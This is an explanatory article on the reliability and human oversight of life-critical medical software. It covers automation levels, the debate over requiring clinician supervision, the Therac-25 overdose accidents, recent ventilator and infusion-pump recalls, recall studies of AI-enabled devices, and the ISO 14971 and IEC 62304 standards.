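# Reliability and human oversight of software in life-critical medical care

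## What counts as life-critical medical software, and what is asked of it

Life-critical medical software is software whose failure can kill or seriously injure a patient before anyone can correct it. It runs ventilators, drug pumps and defibrillators, raises alarms, and helps staff decide which emergency to treat first. Writers on the subject repeatedly demand that it keep working, or fail safely, in an emergency, and that no machine take over life support without human oversight. Few people dispute the first demand, but the second has drawn considerable criticism in recent years, much of it from doctors.

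A patient in intensive care who cannot breathe unaided depends on several programs at once. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs through a tube, and its software adjusts the valves to hold the pressure and oxygen concentration that staff have chosen. One pump infuses a sedative and another infuses a drug that keeps the blood pressure up, and software in each pump converts the ordered dose into a motor speed. A bedside monitor converts signals from a finger clip, chest electrodes and a line in an artery into numbers, and an alarm program compares those numbers with preset limits. The hospital's electronic record holds the orders, allergies and laboratory results that staff use to work out doses. A risk-scoring program on a server elsewhere uses much of this information to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate.

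These programs differ in risk, largely because of how much time a person has to step in when they fail. The time to harm is the time between a failure and serious injury if nobody intervenes. The takeover time is how long a person needs to notice the failure, reach the patient, understand the problem and act. Software is life-critical when the time to harm can be shorter than the takeover time. If the ventilator stops, brain injury can begin within minutes. If the risk score stops, the nurses still make their rounds, and the loss may never harm a patient. Whether software is life-critical therefore depends on the ward as well as the code. A nurse at the bedside can disconnect a failed ventilator and start ventilating the patient by hand in well under a minute, but a nurse three rooms away may arrive too late.

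US law defines a life-supporting or life-sustaining device by its function. Under the federal definition, which FindLaw reproduces, the device must be essential to a bodily function important to the continuation of life, or provide information essential to that function. This includes bedside monitors, which provide information but don't treat patients. It is less clear whether it includes risk scores, since staff can often learn the same thing by examining the patient. Software can also cause harm without stopping. For example, a program that sorts emergency calls can rate a heart attack as less urgent than it is (under-triage), leaving the caller waiting while every screen in the dispatch centre looks normal.

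### From advice to full automation

Decision support is software that advises a clinician, who then decides and acts. One example is the BEACON Caresystem, the subject of *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*. It combines measurements of the patient's breath and metabolism with mathematical models of the lungs, circulation and blood acidity to propose ventilator settings. A doctor then decides whether to change the settings.

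A closed-loop device measures a patient, computes a change in treatment and delivers it without a fresh instruction each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), lists ventilators that adjust inspired oxygen to the oxygen in the patient's blood, infusion systems that follow blood pressure, anaesthesia machines that follow brain activity, and automatic insulin delivery. Von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues (2020), in *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, reserve the term physiological closed-loop control for systems that regulate some variable of the patient. This excludes many automatic functions, such as a standard ventilator holding a set air pressure. They also point out that ordinary intensive care already contains a loop, in which a clinician reads the measurements,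 compares them with a target and changes the settings. When the clinician is absent, the loop opens and nothing adjusts the ventilation if the patient gets worse.

How much a person does while the software runs varies. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, as the doctor does with BEACON. Under supervised automation, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Several commercial oxygen controllers for newborns work this way. They raise and lower the inspired oxygen as the infant's blood oxygen changes, while staff choose the target range and keep watch. Under full automation, nobody has the job of watching, or nobody could step in before harm occurs. The implanted defibrillator is a clear example. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), in *How Do Defibrillators Work*, describes a device that constantly monitors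 the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, often to a patient who has already passed out.

Some devices move along this scale during use. NHLBI also describes a wearable defibrillator, a vest that sounds an alert before it delivers a shock. The wearer can switch the alert off to prevent a needless shock, and the whole sequence takes about a minute. A conscious wearer therefore supervises the vest, but when the wearer is unconscious, and probably does need the shock, the vest is fully automated. Staffing can have the same effect, since a closed-loop ventilator that is officially supervised may have nobody within reach at night.

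Other writers use these terms more loosely. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), describes "human in the loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and extends it to the people who design, approve and monitor a system over its life. An AMIA chart uses "human on the loop" for supervised automation and "human out of the loop" for software that acts without human review.

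In August 2026 FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of model that composes text or images. The paper contains a finer scale with two axes. The first has four steps, which FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* gives as non-directive output, output that directs an action, action under professional supervision, and full autonomy. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a health risk score as an example of the lowest step and software that prescribes medication by itself as an example of the highest. The distinction between informing and directing is useful in emergencies, because a doctor with no time to think may treat an instruction on a screen as an order. FDA's paper is a request for comment and sets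 no policy. It leaves open how much scrutiny each combination of step and consequences would bring, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Reliability, availability and safety

Engineers distinguish between reliability, availability and safety. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. Reliability is "continuity of correct service", availability is "readiness for correct service", and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

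The first two can differ widely. Suppose a ventilator's software crashes about once a day and restarts in thirty seconds. The machine is available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but a patient who needs it for ten days will almost certainly have an interruption. A public defibrillator on a station wall sits unused for years and then has to work for a few minutes, so the important measure is failure on demand, the probability that it fails when somebody needs it. Flat batteries matter more here than crashes, so NHLBI stresses regular maintenance.

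Safety differs from both, because a machine that does nothing can be safe. When a radiation therapy machine detects a fault and shuts off its beam, it has failed safely, since the patient misses a session and the clinic books another. Stopping is among the worst things a ventilator can do, so for a ventilator safety is close to reliability, and the designers must keep it working in some reduced form after a fault. Avižienis and colleagues call this a degraded mode, in which a system still provides some of the needed services. A closed-loop ventilator might, for instance, stop adjusting itself but keep delivering breaths at fixed settings while it sounds an alarm.

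FDA uses the term "fallback mode" for the state a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. Its guidance does not prescribe one correct fallback, and could not, because the effect of stopping depends on the treatment. If a pump delivering an opioid stops, the patient may be in pain but will keep breathing. If the same fault stops a pump delivering a drug that maintains blood pressure, the patient's pressure can collapse within minutes. A device must also detect a fault before it can enter fallback mode. If a loose sensor sends a plausible but wrong reading, the controller detects no fault and continues automatic control.

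When a device cannot safely stop, the staff who can take over from it are part of the system that keeps the patient alive. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, by which a system avoids failure despite a fault, from maintenance, which needs an outside agent such as a repairman. They also observe that repair is a form of fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the people who do it. On that view, a ventilator that can stop may still be part of a system that continues to operate, but only if a nurse can ventilate the patient in time with a hand-squeezed bag.

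### The two claims

The first claim, that the software must keep working or fail safely, rests on how quickly a failure can harm the patient. In an emergency the patient depends on the device for something the body cannot go without for long. Finding a software fault, or fetching and setting up a replacement, usually takes longer than the patient has, and everyone who could help may already be busy with the same emergency. The designers must therefore either prevent the failure or make sure it leaves the device in a harmless state. If the device has no harmless state, they must prevent the failure or provide a degraded mode.

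No software always works, and a rule requiring it to do so would ban every ventilator. Avižienis and colleagues set a more modest standard for a dependable system, the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Someone then has to set numerical limits on how frequent and severe failures can be. Those limits also depend on what backup is available. A controller that fails now and then may be tolerable if a spare machine and a trained person are always at the bedside, but it may not be in an ambulance with one paramedic.

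The second claim is that a machine should not take over life support without a person who oversees it. Designers write or train a controller with certain cases in mind, but patients differ from one another, and the same patient changes as the illness develops or as staff add other treatments. FDA lists all of these as hazards. It adds that a device may rely on a single measured variable where accepted practice is to assess the whole patient. Suppose one lung collapses in a patient whose ventilator controls oxygen automatically. The controller responds to falling blood oxygen by giving more oxygen, which may keep the reading near its target for a while and hide the collapse. A nurse can see that one side of the chest has stopped moving. The argument is that no designer can list such cases in advance, so someone who is not confined to the device's measurements must be able to take over.

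This argument supports having a person who *can* take over, which supervised automation provides. It doesn't support requiring a person to approve each change, as its advocates sometimes want. AMIA holds a separate principle that the greater the potential harm, the greater the need for human oversight, and that systems which act directly on patient data alone should face the strictest regulatory scrutiny. Life support is at the top of any scale of potential harm, so the principle seems to require the closest supervision there.

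The implanted defibrillator is a problem for both versions. No overseer could arrive in time during a cardiac arrest, so a rule that required one would in effect forbid the device. People do oversee it at other times. A clinician programs it for the patient's condition beforehand, checks it at office visits, and may receive reports of shocks through a remote monitor. Either the second claim has an exception for cases where harm would come before anyone could take over, or "oversees" has to include this work before and after the event. The exception is the more candid reading, because a later check can't help the patient during the arrest.

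### The case against a required overseer

The main counter-argument is that people are slow, tired and often absent. The law professor Nicholson Price applies it to medical AI in general. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that physicians are poorly prepared to supervise these systems, and in an interview with Michigan Law he said they are often unavailable as well. His example is a tool that can do some of an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist must double-check every answer, the tool is useless in places that lack one, which are the places that need it most. The argument also has some force for life support. FDA lists emergency response and surges of patients among the situations where closed-loop devices could help, and in a surge the realistic alternative to an unwatched automatic ventilator may be an unwatched manual one.

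Having a person present does not ensure safety either. Price points to lack of time, gaps in training, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) adds that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it does make. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) take a similar view in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, but propose designs that would strengthen clinicians' vigilance.

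Human oversight can also give false comfort. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Overriding the tool takes time and paperwork and exposes the doctor to blame if the tool was right. They argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" in a *Lancet* article, whose summary the health-information network HIFA reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). Human involvement may even make results worse. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), AI systems alone can outperform people using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, although such tasks cover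 only part of clinical practice.

Most of this criticism concerns software that offers a diagnosis or a score for a clinician to approve. Someone supervising a ventilator has a different job. An alarm often sounds when something goes wrong, and a falling oxygen reading is easier to notice than a misread scan. But the supervisor has minutes to act where the thyroid doctor has days, so any delay is more dangerous.

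The two sides would have to settle whether a supervisor prevents more harm than the supervisor adds. The harm prevented is the harm the automatic controller would do alone, multiplied by the fraction the supervisor catches in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller would harm ten patients over 10,000 days of treatment, and that a supervisor rescues six of them but harms two others through mistaken interventions. Supervision then spares four patients. If engineers improve the controller until it would harm only one patient, the supervisor will almost never see an error and will have perhaps one chance in three of catching it. If mistaken interventions still harm two patients, patients overall would be better off without the supervisor.

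Defenders of oversight can accept that inequality and try to raise the fraction caught. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Duke Health reports four conditions that Davy van de Sande and two co-authors set for oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. An intensive care nurse with one patient may meet all four, but a nurse who is watching six ventilators and answering the telephone probably lacks the time to assess the outputs, whatever the hospital's policy on supervision.

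*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Price wants regulators to test medical AI under the assumption of minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. An audit of a program that reads scans may find a missed tumour in time to help the patient. Audits can also lead to corrections in a ventilator's software, but usually only after the patient affected by the fault has recovered or died.

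## How software faults injure patients

A radiation therapy machine can fail safely by shutting off its beam, but the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. It traces two faults to the program and records how AECL responded to each injury.

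### The Therac-25 accidents

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the radiation and evened out the rest. A turntable carried both sets of equipment and rotated the right one into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would reach a patient while the target and filter were out of its path.

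An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that kept the beam off if the equipment was in the wrong place. AECL left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to make the same checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from code for the older Therac-6, and left little documentation. In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but did not justify the figure. The analysis excluded programming errors because AECL reasoned that testing had already reduced them.

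| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; the burn would have required a hip replacement |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than at Yakima in 1987 | Skin ulcer and grafts; survived |
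| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The figures in the table are rough because the dose varied greatly between machines when clinics simulated the faults.

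At Tyler in March 1986, the operator was preparing to give a patient 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor up to change it to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed the prescription as verified. When she started the beam, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again. The patient had felt something like an electric shock the first time and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator was outside the shielded room and could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

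The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program running at the same time finish in a certain order. Once the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, the program could treat the prescription as complete and begin setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The magnet routine checked whether the operator had gone back to edit the prescription, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first part of that time. If she changed the mode and returned to the bottom line within the eight seconds, a separate routine moved the turntable to the electron position while the beam settings stayed at X-ray strength. The software apparently had no check to catch the mismatch.

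The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, which is partly why AECL's engineers could not reproduce it. They spent a day testing the machine after the March accident, reportedly told the clinic that it could not overdose a patient, and suggested an electrical problem. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient was burned on the face. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL reproduced it only after he explained how fast the operator had to type.

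The operator's decision to press "P" was reasonable given what she could see. The chambers that measured the dose had saturated, so a huge overdose appeared on the screen as an underdose. Many error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume with one key, up to five times in a row. Pauses were common, and another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to them, an early case of what hospitals now call alarm fatigue. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

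The accident at Yakima in 1987 came from a different fault. Before treatment, the operator could rotate the turntable to a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed where the beam would fall. The software then had to confirm that the turntable had moved back. While it waited for the setup to finish, it ran a test routine several hundred times, and each pass added one to a counter. The software checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero. The full beam came on with no target in place, and the patient received thousands of rads instead of the 86 his doctors had prescribed. An FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident.

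### Failures in the code and in the company

Both mistakes were easy to correct once found. AECL fixed the counter by having the program set it to a nonzero constant instead of adding one each time. Leveson and Turner consider the individual errors less important than the surrounding design, in which tasks shared data without proper synchronisation and no independent device checked the result.

The best evidence that hardware protection can keep a software fault from injuring patients comes from the Therac-20, which had the same editing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Some of these corrections triggered the fault, but the protective circuits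 kept the beam off. The Therac-25 lacked these circuits, and the same fault killed two patients in Tyler, Texas.

AECL also had no effective system for following up reports of injuries. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a turntable switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn a few months later, the staff did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of that claim. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

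A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position in September 1985, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November, but AECL did not install it at the time. The regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to force a full reset, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. After the second Tyler accident, AECL first responded with a letter asking clinics to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor its hazards. An AECL manager later acknowledged that the changes planned after Tyler, which the company had still not installed nine months later, would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima.

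Regulation also had gaps. The FDA had allowed the machine to be sold after a notification that it was substantially equivalent to existing products, and hospitals then had no legal duty to report injuries from devices. Still, the FDA rejected several versions of AECL's repair plan as incomplete, and in February 1987 it asked the company to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment with the machine.

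### From a fault to an injury

The Tyler accidents followed a sequence that also fits other injuries from software. Avižienis and colleagues call its three steps fault, error and failure. A fault is a mistake in a program or its design, and it may do nothing for years. When circumstances trigger the fault, it puts the device into a wrong state, or error, such as X-ray beam settings with the turntable in the electron position. The error leads to a wrong output, or failure, here a beam thousands of times too concentrated for living tissue. Whether the patient is then harmed depends on the remaining barriers, such as an interlock, an alarm or a nurse with a hand-squeezed breathing bag.

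Designers can break the chain from software fault to injury at any point, but a barrier can protect patients even from a fault that nobody has found. The final repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

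Recent recalls of life-support devices show the same chain of events. The FDA counts corrections as recalls, so the devices often stay in use while the manufacturer updates the software or the instructions. A Class I recall, the most serious type, means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

The closest parallel to Tyler is the NOxBOXi, which delivers nitric oxide, an inhaled gas that relaxes the blood vessels of the lungs. FDA's *Alert* of November 2025 classified its correction as the most serious type. Pressing buttons in rapid succession, without waiting for the device to respond, can cause an internal fault, which FDA attributes to "software design". According to instructions reprinted in RT Magazine, the device may then shut down or restart. The instructions advise clinicians to press buttons slowly and to switch to manual mode after a restart. Manual mode is a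 real barrier because it restores the gas without the part of the system that failed. The advice to press slowly is a weak barrier, like AECL's letter about the up-arrow key, because clinicians are most likely to hurry when a patient is getting worse.

In other recalls, the fault is in the safeguard itself. Philips began a recall of its Trilogy Evo ventilators in March 2026, and FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Philips Respironics Trilogy Evo Universal* (2026) identifies the affected software as version 1.05.15.00. FDA's broader *Ventilator Correction* notice for the Trilogy Evo platform also classifies the recall as the most serious type. According to FDA recall data copied by ItsRecalled, the EV300 model was recalled because its alarm for an obstructed airway may take up to four breaths to sound, which is later than the relevant standards allow. At 15 breaths a minute, that is up to 16 seconds.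 A nurse at the bedside could probably make up for the delay, but a parent asleep in the next room already needs most of the available time to wake and reach the patient. In a parallel recall, the patient may receive a different volume of air from the one staff set when the ventilator is used with some types of nebuliser, a device that turns liquid medicine into mist.

A wrong display can be dangerous even while the treatment is correct. Fresenius Kabi recalled the software of its Ivenix infusion pump in early 2026 because of two anomalies. According to AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026), one is that the pump may show the wrong remaining charge after running on its battery for a long time. The pump can still deliver the right dose, but if the displayed charge is too high, a nurse moving a patient between wards or working through a power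 cut has no reason to look for a power source. Unless a separate low-battery alarm sounds in time, the pump may stop delivering the drug without warning.

By contrast, the fault in Resmed's Astral ventilators is in the hardware. A component can leak and damage a circuit board, and the ventilator may then enter what the company calls a "fail-safe state". FDA's *Ventilator Correction* for the Astral explains that therapy then stops and an alarm sounds at full volume. By 23 June 2026, Resmed had reported five serious injuries and no deaths. Stopping is not safe for a patient who cannot breathe unaided, so FDA advised users to keep backup equipment ready. Because replacement boards were scarce, it also advised them to keep using the ventilator in the meantime.

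Having someone nearby may not be enough if that person does not understand the fault. In 2024 Hamilton Medical recalled some ventilators because a software fault could interrupt ventilation. MedTech Dive reported that staff could restart ventilation in four ways, including choosing new settings or turning the machine off and on. However, the company warned that the problem might last until the user understood it, which lengthens the takeover time.

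### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

None of these notices attributes the fault to AI. Several research groups have examined recalls of devices on FDA's public list of AI-enabled products. Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This pathway generally does not require a prospective trial in patients. FDA also required only a 510(k) notification for the Therac-25.

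Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), matched 950 devices to FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delay or loss of function for 44. About 43 per cent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

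That percentage may be misleading. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single problem could produce several, and many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Their estimate of the share of devices with no recall after a given time is a better guide, because it allows for devices that were followed only briefly. It was 96.6 per cent after one year and 91.8 per cent after five. About 3.4 per cent of devices therefore had a recall in the first year, against an average of 1.2 per cent in each of the next four, so recalls do appear to be concentrated in the first year.

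Devices for which FDA's summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found weaker evidence for such a link. Of the 903 devices they studied, 43 had a recall. Recalls affected 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of devices with one. Much of this difference disappeared after they adjusted for other features, such as whether the software was part of a physical machine. For devices with no information about clinical studies, the estimated hazard, or rate of recall over time, was 1.39 times that of devices with a study (95 per cent confidence interval 0.84 to 3.52). The data are therefore compatible with no difference or even a slightly lower rate.

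Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80 per cent probability that the ratio exceeded one. Both studies are observational, and a company that runs clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. There is a case for asking for such studies before sale regardless of these ratios, since a study can find errors before they reach many patients.

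The link between incorrect use and recalls is larger but also uncertain. Of 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 were recalled, and their estimated hazard of recall was 3.33 times that of devices without such a report, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike those it was developed for. But they counted every report up to the end of August 2024, so a recall may have prompted some of the reports that seem to predict it.

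In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) examined the root causes recorded for 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices. They found "use error" in only two, while software design accounted for 68, or 42 per cent. Software design accounted for 7 per cent of recalls of all 510(k) devices, but for 32 per cent among devices that depend on software, which is the fairer comparison.

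The disagreement over use probably reflects how people fill in the records. The root cause comes mainly from the manufacturer's investigation after a recall, while the usage code comes from incident reports and safety notices. If a confusing screen leads a nurse to enter the wrong value, the incident report may describe a usage problem, and the manufacturer may later find a fault in the software design. The operator's typing at Tyler could have been described either way.

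### What recall counts cannot show

Recall counts miss injuries and faults that nobody reports. In 1989 the head of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990, so this figure does not indicate the present rate, but manufacturers can still correct faults without telling customers. BMC Medical upgraded the firmware of 20,160 breathing devices at a US warehouse in late 2024. RT Magazine reported that FDA classified this as a Class I recall only in August 2026, after the company reported it retrospectively. The Lee study also excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. Such updates may be a large share of software corrections, because companies can often change software remotely.

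A large number of recalls may partly reflect good reporting. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in the Lee study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch products early may be responsible. Larger companies may also have more devices in use and better systems for detecting and reporting faults, and the data cannot separate these explanations. A recall's class also does not reliably indicate how dangerous a fault is, because it depends on what regulators know at the time. The FDA put AECL's recall after the Hamilton accident in Class II, which covers cases where serious harm is only a remote possibility. Four of the six overdoses, two at Yakima and two at Tyler, happened later.

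Recall records also don't count how often people use a device. In a hypothetical example, two pump models are each recalled once after ten unexpected stoppages. If staff used the first model ten million times and the second ten thousand times, the first stopped once in a million uses and the second once in a thousand, but the recall data would show one recall for each. Estimating a device's failure rate per use requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures, and confirming a very low rate takes a great deal of use or testing.

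The studies also provide little evidence about AI in life support. Of the 903 devices in the Ren study, 692 were in radiology, where AI software mostly helps doctors to read or process images. An error in a scan can be fatal, but a doctor usually has more time to question it than a nurse has to replace a stopped ventilator. Devices that combined software with a physical machine had an estimated hazard of recall 4.45 times that of standalone software, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. That comparison is more relevant to life support, although the group includes scanners and other equipment that does not keep patients alive. Two of the six implants in the study were recalled, but six devices are too few to give a useful rate.

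## How reliability is specified and shown

Before a manufacturer can show that a ventilator is reliable enough, it must decide how often the ventilator may fail. It does this under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. ISO reviewed the third edition, ISO (2019), in 2025 and confirmed it as current. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares these definitions with those of other industries.

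The analysis follows the chain set out in *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), in which a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, and then to harm. For a ventilator, the hazard might be loss of breathing support. The software crashes and the backup does not start, so the patient receives no air (the hazardous situation) and suffers brain injury (the harm). BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* points out that software is not itself a hazard. Much of the work is finding these sequences of events and the points where something could interrupt them.

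Under ISO 14971, each manufacturer sets its own scales of probability and severity and decides which combinations to accept. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that helps manufacturers comply with these standards, describes how to derive a failure limit for the software from those decisions. The manufacturer starts with the harm, takes the highest probability it has accepted for that harm, and works backwards through the events that lead to it. For example, with invented figures, a manufacturer might accept one death in ten million hours of ventilation and expect the alarm and the nurse to save nine patients in ten when the ventilator stops. The software may then stop at most once in a million hours. In a home where a sleeping relative would save only five in ten, the limit would be once in five million hours.

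### The software safety classes

A second standard, IEC 62304, governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. It sorts software by the worst harm it could still contribute to after the manufacturer has added protective measures outside the software. In class A, no hazardous situation with an unacceptable risk remains. In class B, injury is possible but serious injury is not. Class C covers death and serious injury, and the Johner Institute cites ventilation control as an example. Unclassified software counts as class C.

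The class determines how much work the developer must do. The table combines the Johner Institute's account of a 2015 amendment with a summary of the 2006 text in *Verification of Medical Device Software in Compliance with IEC 62304 1:2006* (2023) by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools.

| Duty | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan and written requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
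| Tests of the complete software | Since 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Documented architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verification of each unit, and tests of units working together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design of each unit | No | No | Yes |
| Extra checks on each unit, such as event order, fault handling and boundary values | No | No | Yes |

The last row covers both kinds of fault found in the Therac-25.

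A manufacturer can lower the software's safety class by adding a control outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a motor or a second system on its own hardware. A program that monitors another program within the same software system does not qualify. The control can also be a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them, so human review can reduce the design work and testing that the standard requires for a program that proposes drug doses. The manufacturer must show that the check works, usually through usability tests. Tests of alert volunteers in a quiet room reveal little about how well a nurse checks doses at four in the morning, so the patient may end up with both a less carefully built program and a check by a tired nurse.

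When manufacturers classify software, they must assume that it will fail because, according to the 2006 text, there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failure with traditional statistical methods. People disagree about whether this assumption also applies to risk estimates. Cambridge Network's *Will my medical device software fail?* quotes an annex that would set the probability of failure to 1 there too. The Johner Institute holds that the assumption applies only to classification, and cites Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions. Under the stricter reading, almost any software that can kill has an unacceptable risk unless something outside it protects the patient. The looser reading is easier to apply, but the manufacturer must justify its estimate of the probability of failure.

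The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, with its 2015 amendment (IEC, 2015), remains in force. The draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, merging classes B and C into the upper one, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee had received nearly 1,500 comments and was preparing another draft, so publication may not come until 2029.

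Neither edition converts a class into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a good development process can establish by itself. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has one chance in twelve of missing its target. The Johner Institute suggests that a manufacturer that follows good practice and tests nearly all of its code may assume at most one failure in 100 uses for new software, and about one in 1,000 for software with a long record. These rules of thumb are far from one failure in a million hours.

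### Failures per hour and failures on demand

Littlewood and Strigini recommend specifying a failure rate over time for a system that actively controls a dangerous process, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when something else has gone wrong. A ventilator is the first kind. If it fails once per million hours of use, a patient who needs it for ten days has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of a failure, and 10,000 ventilators in constant use would have about 88 failures a year.

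A public defibrillator needs a figure for its probability of failure on demand. This probability depends on the time between checks, because parts can break unnoticed while the device hangs on the wall. Suppose a component breaks on average once in 100,000 hours. If someone inspects the device monthly, a broken component goes unnoticed for half a month on average, and the chance that it is broken when a bystander opens the case is about one in 270. With a daily self-test, the chance is about one in 8,000. Such self-tests do little against software faults, which are present from the first day and cause a failure only when a particular input occurs.

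Many devices need both a failure rate over time and a probability of failure on demand. An implanted defibrillator may give a needless shock at any time, but it must also deliver the right shock on demand. A ventilator runs continuously, but its alarm and fallback mode act only when needed. An alarm also needs separate figures for missed emergencies and false alarms, since a designer can usually improve either by making the other worse.

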